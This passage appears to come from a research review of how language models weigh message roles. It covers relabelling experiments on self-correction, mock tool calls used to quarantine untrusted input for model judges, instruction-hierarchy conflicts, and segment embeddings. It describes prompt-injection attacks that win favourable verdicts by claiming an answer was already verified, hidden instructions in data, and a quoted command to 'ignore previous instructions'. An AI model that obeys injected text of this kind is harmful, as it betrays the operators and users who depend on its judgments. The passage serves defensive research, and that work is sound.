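Changing almost any word in a prompt shifts a model's predictions a little, so Li and colleagues compared the effect of changing a message's role with that of changing an ordinary word. They placed the same neutral text in assistant, user and system messages, and also kept it in a user message while changing one word before it, such as "hospital" to "school". In models that could recognise their own messages, changing the word shifted next-token predictions by a median of 8 per cent as much as changing the role from user to assistant. In models that neither recognised their own messages nor marked them internally, the figure was 81 per cent, so the assistant marker mattered little more than an ordinary word. The texts contained no instructions, and roles might matter more in texts that give them.

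### One false claim in several roles

*The Self-Correction Illusion* uses relabelling to study why models often miss errors in their own reasoning but catch the same errors in text from elsewhere. The experimenters gave a model a problem and inserted a false statement, such as "5 × 16 = 96", as one of the model's own thoughts. They kept only the problems where the model failed to correct the statement over the next two turns. They then asked the model to audit its reasoning and identify any wrong intermediate result.

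In the baseline, the false claim appeared only in the model's thoughts. The other versions each added a second copy, either in a user message, in a tool message as a calculator's output, or in a system message between tags containing the word "memory". An automatic check confirmed that the copies were identical byte for byte. A judge model recorded whether the response explicitly rejected the claim. The main runs covered nine models in 12 combinations of model and problem type, with 30 problems in each.

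At least one relabelled version significantly raised the correction rate in 10 of the 12 combinations, or 9 after adjusting for multiple comparisons. The two exceptions had baselines of 67 and 77 per cent, which left less room for improvement. The table shows the percentage of responses that rejected the claim in five combinations.

| Model and problems | Thoughts only | User message | Tool message | System message, "memory" tags |
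|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, arithmetic | 16.7 | 43.3 | 43.3 | 70.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, logic puzzles | 0.0 | 80.0 | 56.7 | 63.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, arithmetic | 0.0 | 60.0 | 3.3 | 86.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, logic puzzles | 0.0 | 93.3 | 26.7 | 76.7 |
| GPT-4o, arithmetic | 40.0 | 90.0 | 86.7 | 83.3 |

Comparing the user and tool columns gives the best estimate of a role effect, because in both the bare claim is in its own message. On arithmetic, the difference between them is 57 points for Llama and zero for Qwen. The comparison isn't perfect, since the tool message also names a calculator, but it suggests that the effect of a role varies greatly between models.

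*The Self-Correction Illusion* puts more emphasis on the difference between the model's thoughts and the system message. Several controls, all with Qwen2.5-72B on arithmetic, help explain that difference.

| Presentation of the claim | Correction rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Thoughts only, no wrapper | 16.7 |
| Repeated in a second block of thoughts | 23.3 |
| Square brackets | 33.3 |
| Prefix "NOTE" | 36.7 |
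| XML tags containing "x", no role | 40.0 |
| System message, "xqzy" tags | 30.0 |
| System message, "note" tags | 50.0 |
| System message, "context" or "reference" tags | 53.3 |
| System message, "retrieved" tags | 63.3 |
| System message, "memory" tags | 70.0 |

Repeating the claim among the model's thoughts raised the rate by only two problems out of 30, which could easily be chance, so repetition can't explain most of the rise to 70 per cent. Adding brackets, a prefix or role-free tags raised the rate by 17 to 23 points. The "memory" version raised it a further 30 points above the role-free tags, and the paper attributes that difference to the role.

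However, that last step changes three things at once. The claim moves into a system message, the word in the tags changes from "x" to "memory", and the claim gets a message to itself. (Text in a chat prompt normally belongs to some message, so the "role-free" tags were presumably inside a message that had a role of its own.)

The nonsense tag helps to separate these changes. With "xqzy" tags, the system message scored 30 per cent, 10 points less than the role-free tags and 40 less than the same system message with "memory" tags. The system role therefore brought no detectable benefit when the tag had no meaning, and the whole 30-point gain depended on the choice of word. An appendix to the paper comes close to this reading by attributing the decisive share to the tag's wording, but the abstract attributes the failure to correct errors largely to the role label.

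The word "memory" may work only in a system message. The experimenters could test this by putting the claim between "memory" tags in a user message. A rate near 70 per cent would show that the system role was unnecessary, while a rate near 40 per cent would suggest that the word and the role work together.

Small differences in the table mean little. When the experimenters reran two of the versions with the same settings, the baseline rose from 16.7 to 30.0 per cent and the "memory" version from 70.0 to 80.0 per cent. They attribute these changes to the software running the model. The gain from the "memory" version also varied with the wording of the audit request, from 6.7 to 53.3 points across five paraphrases. The 40-point gap between "xqzy" and "memory" is harder to dismiss, with a p-value of 0.0002.

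### Flagging an error and avoiding it

The correction rate counts only responses that explicitly reject the false claim, so a response that ignores the claim and reaches the right answer does not count. Qwen gave the right final answer to 76.7 per cent of the arithmetic problems in the baseline and 80.0 per cent in the "memory" version, so it usually avoided the error without mentioning it.

With the "memory" version, Llama's correction rate rose from zero to 86.7 per cent, but its accuracy fell from 70.0 to 56.7 per cent. With the tool message, its correction rate was only 3.3 per cent, but it answered 86.7 per cent of the problems correctly. None of the changes in final accuracy was statistically significant, though with only 30 problems the study could have missed a moderate change. The labels clearly affected how often the models mentioned the error, but there is little evidence that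 they helped the models solve the problems.

Another test in the paper, using arithmetic problems that Qwen had previously solved, found a large effect on its answers. When a false claim appeared among Qwen's own thoughts, Qwen adopted it in its final answer 83.3 per cent of the time. When the claim was in a user, tool or system message, the rate was at most 3.3 per cent, about the same as with no false claim. This comparison also changes more than the role, because a thought is part of an assistant turn and the other versions are separate messages. Ordinary wording could also have a large effect. When the experimenters told the model to treat the claim as true and not verify it, adoption rose from 3.3 to 70 per cent.

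### Untrusted text in a mock tool call

Because tool results rank lowest in the instruction hierarchy, a developer might try to protect a model by presenting untrusted text as the result of a call to a tool that doesn't exist. *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs* (Gros and Gleave, 2026) tested this defence on seven models judging other models' answers.

The experiment compared five layouts. The first put everything in a user message, and the second moved the judging instructions to the system message. The third also moved the untrusted answer into a mock tool result, after an invented tool call from the assistant. The last two added warnings not to trust the answer, one without the tool call and one with it.

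For each layout, an attacking model had seven attempts to write a string that would win a favourable verdict, with feedback after each. Gros and Gleave repeated the search 18 times with three attacking models and tested the best string from each on 60 new items. The table shows the average success rate, in per cent, when the judge had to decide whether an answer to a school mathematics problem matched the reference answer. The attack strings contained no solution.

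| Judge | User only | System and user | Mock tool | System and user, with warning | Mock tool, with warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 28 | 43 | 60 | 2 | 63 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 71 | 75 | 97 | 65 | 94 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58 | 66 | 91 | 36 | 28 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43 | 57 | 91 | 52 | 85 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 48 | 26 | 53 | 34 | 15 |
| Qwen3.5 Flash | 50 | 52 | 80 | 36 | 68 |
| Qwen3 8B | 89 | 91 | 100 | 81 | 99 |

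Moving the answer from the user message to the mock tool result raised the success rate for all seven judges, by 9 to 34 points. A warning almost eliminated successful attacks on GPT-5.4 without the tool call, but it had no such benefit with the tool call. Gros and Gleave compared layouts with and without the tool call 60 times, across this task and two others in which the judge scored an answer or chose between two. Attacks succeeded significantly more often with the tool call in 29 comparisons and less often in one. The other 30 were inconclusive.

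These results are strong evidence against relying on mock tool calls for security, at least with the models' default settings. Most of the judges used no extended reasoning. When Gros and Gleave turned on extended reasoning for GPT-5.4-mini and replayed the mathematics attacks, their success rate with the mock tool call fell from 97 to 27 per cent.

The results are weaker evidence about the tool marker. The tool layouts also add a description of the tool and an invented request, and they put the answer in a separate message at the end. The attack strings differ too, because each search optimised its strings for one layout. Optimising for each layout is a sensible way to compare defences, since real attackers adapt, but measuring the effect of the role marker would require running the same strings in every layout.

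Gros and Gleave suggest that models may trust tool results because they usually contain accurate information in training. Many of the successful attacks claimed that a system had already verified the answer. A model could give little authority to instructions in tool results and still believe the claims in them, and an attacker targeting a judge only needs the judge to believe the claims. This explanation fits an earlier test that Gros and Gleave cite, in which GPT-4o-mini obeyed a direct command to ignore previous instructions 1 per cent of the time when the command was in a dummy tool's output. But the test used one model and a simple attack. The role probes of Ye and colleagues suggest another possible factor, since text in a user's style still registered mostly as user text inside tool markers.

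### Giving each instruction both roles

A model may tend to follow one of two conflicting instructions regardless of which role gives it. Testing each pair twice, with the roles reversed, controls for this. *Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) did this with six kinds of conflict, such as English against French or at least 300 words against fewer than 50. Combining these with 100 writing tasks and both role assignments gave 1,200 prompts for each model. The system message contained one requirement, and the user message contained the task and the opposite requirement.

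Reversing the roles mattered because the models had strong biases. All six were biased toward lower case over capitals, for example. If the lower-case instruction had always been in the system message, this bias would have looked like obedience to the operator.

The table shows how often the models met a constraint given alone, and how often they followed only the higher-priority constraint when two conflicted. In the last column, the user message identified the two constraints with readable labels and told the model to follow Constraint 1 over Constraint 2. All figures are percentages.

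| Model | One requirement alone | Priority from the system message | Priority from a written rule and labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 86.4 | 10.1 | 53.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.3 | 6.8 | 52.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89.9 | 14.2 | 79.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.2 | 20.3 | 77.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 85.4 | 42.7 | 80.7 |
| GPT-4o | 90.8 | 47.0 | 75.1 |

The models could meet the requirements, but they did not reliably prioritise the system message. Every model did better with written labels, although the labels came with an explicit rule about precedence. The rule helped much less without the labels. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, scored 37.4 per cent with the rule alone and 79.7 per cent with both, perhaps because the unlabelled prompt didn't show which requirement was Constraint 1.

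A low score for the system message doesn't show that a model ignores roles, because the user's requirement always came later and the model may have followed the most recent instruction. Distance from the task is a less likely explanation, since repeating the task in the system message, next to the operator's requirement, lowered the score in five of the six models. To separate the effects of role and order, the experimenter has to vary both.

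Laddha and colleagues did vary both, and found that Qwen 3 mostly went by the order of the instructions, while gpt-oss followed the developer message. When the operator's policy came last, gpt-oss followed it in about 88 per cent of conflicts with the real developer role, and in 54 to 63 per cent when the same text had only a written label in a user message. But when the policy came first and realistic text surrounded the instructions, the real role lowered the policy's success by 15 to 30 per cent. A test that used only one order could therefore have found that the real role strengthens an instruction or that it weakens it, depending on the order chosen.

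### Reassigning a signal on every token

In models with segment identifiers, an experimenter can change the role of a passage without changing any text. In the design by Wu and colleagues, for example, the experimenter could change the label on the tokens of an embedded command from outside data to user and keep all other labels the same. The position of every token and the delimiters around the passage would also stay the same.

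Wu and colleagues instead trained separate models and compared them. In one comparison, they trained every model on examples without attacks. Average robustness to prompt injection was 50.8 per cent with readable labels, 50.6 per cent with newly added delimiter tokens and 66.4 per cent with segment embeddings. This suggests that training with segment embeddings helps, but it doesn't show how much the finished model depends on them when it reads a prompt.

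In *ASIDE*, Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) changed the signal in a model they had already trained. ASIDE rotates the embeddings of data tokens by 90 degrees, turning each pair of numbers $(a, b)$ into $(-b, a)$. The researchers took 1,000 prompts with an unrelated instruction hidden in the data and removed the rotation from that instruction's tokens only. The model then carried out the hidden instruction almost twice as often. The length, position and wording of the text stayed the same, so none of these can explain the increase.

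The change may still have created a boundary. During training, the special tokens that separated instructions from data had unrotated embeddings. An unrotated passage in the middle of the data might therefore resemble both an instruction and the end of the data block. The experimenter could check this by removing the rotation from a harmless phrase next to the hidden instruction. If the model then obeyed the instruction more often, the boundary would explain at least part of the effect.

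A role signal can also weaken as it passes through a model. Zverev and colleagues trained their own models with segment embeddings and found that a classifier could distinguish instructions from data perfectly in the early layers. In later layers, its accuracy fell to about the level of a model without the embeddings. They also tested whether models followed an unrelated instruction when it appeared among the instructions and ignored it when it appeared in the data. Qwen3 8B scored 45.3 per cent with ordinary delimiters, 34.7 with segment embeddings and 71.4 with ASIDE. Reassigning the labels would therefore be worthwhile even in a model that has a label on every token, because the model may make little use of them.

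### Choosing a test

Even a clear response to relabelling doesn't show how the model finds the role. Edelman and colleagues note that a model might search for the nearest role word that appears to start a message instead of relying on the special tokens. A model using either method would respond to a changed role marker, but only one that searches for role words could be fooled by an imitation in the text. Researchers can distinguish the two methods by adding an imitation marker for a different role, which conflicts with the real marker. The swapped-content test in *The Illusion of Role Separation* creates a similar conflict between the marker and the type of task.

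The table compares these tests with the deletions described earlier.

| Test | What it varies | What it holds fixed | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Role names, boundaries, length, positions and familiarity of the format | Words of the messages and their order | Whether behaviour depends on the chat format |
| Length-matched deletion, with filler in place of markers | Role names and the tokens around each message | Words, order, length and positions | Whether an effect remains when length and position can't explain it |
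| Relabelling | The role that the marker names | Text, place and boundaries, and length if the role words have equally many tokens | Whether the model responds to the named role |
| Nonsense label | Whether the label has a meaning | Text, place and the presence of a labelled boundary | How much of an effect any labelled boundary could produce |
| Conflicting cues | Whether the marker agrees with the style, position or type of task | The text, if only the marker changes | Which cue has more influence when they disagree |
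| Reassigned segment identifier | The role signal on one passage | Every token, position and delimiter | Whether a trained model uses that signal |
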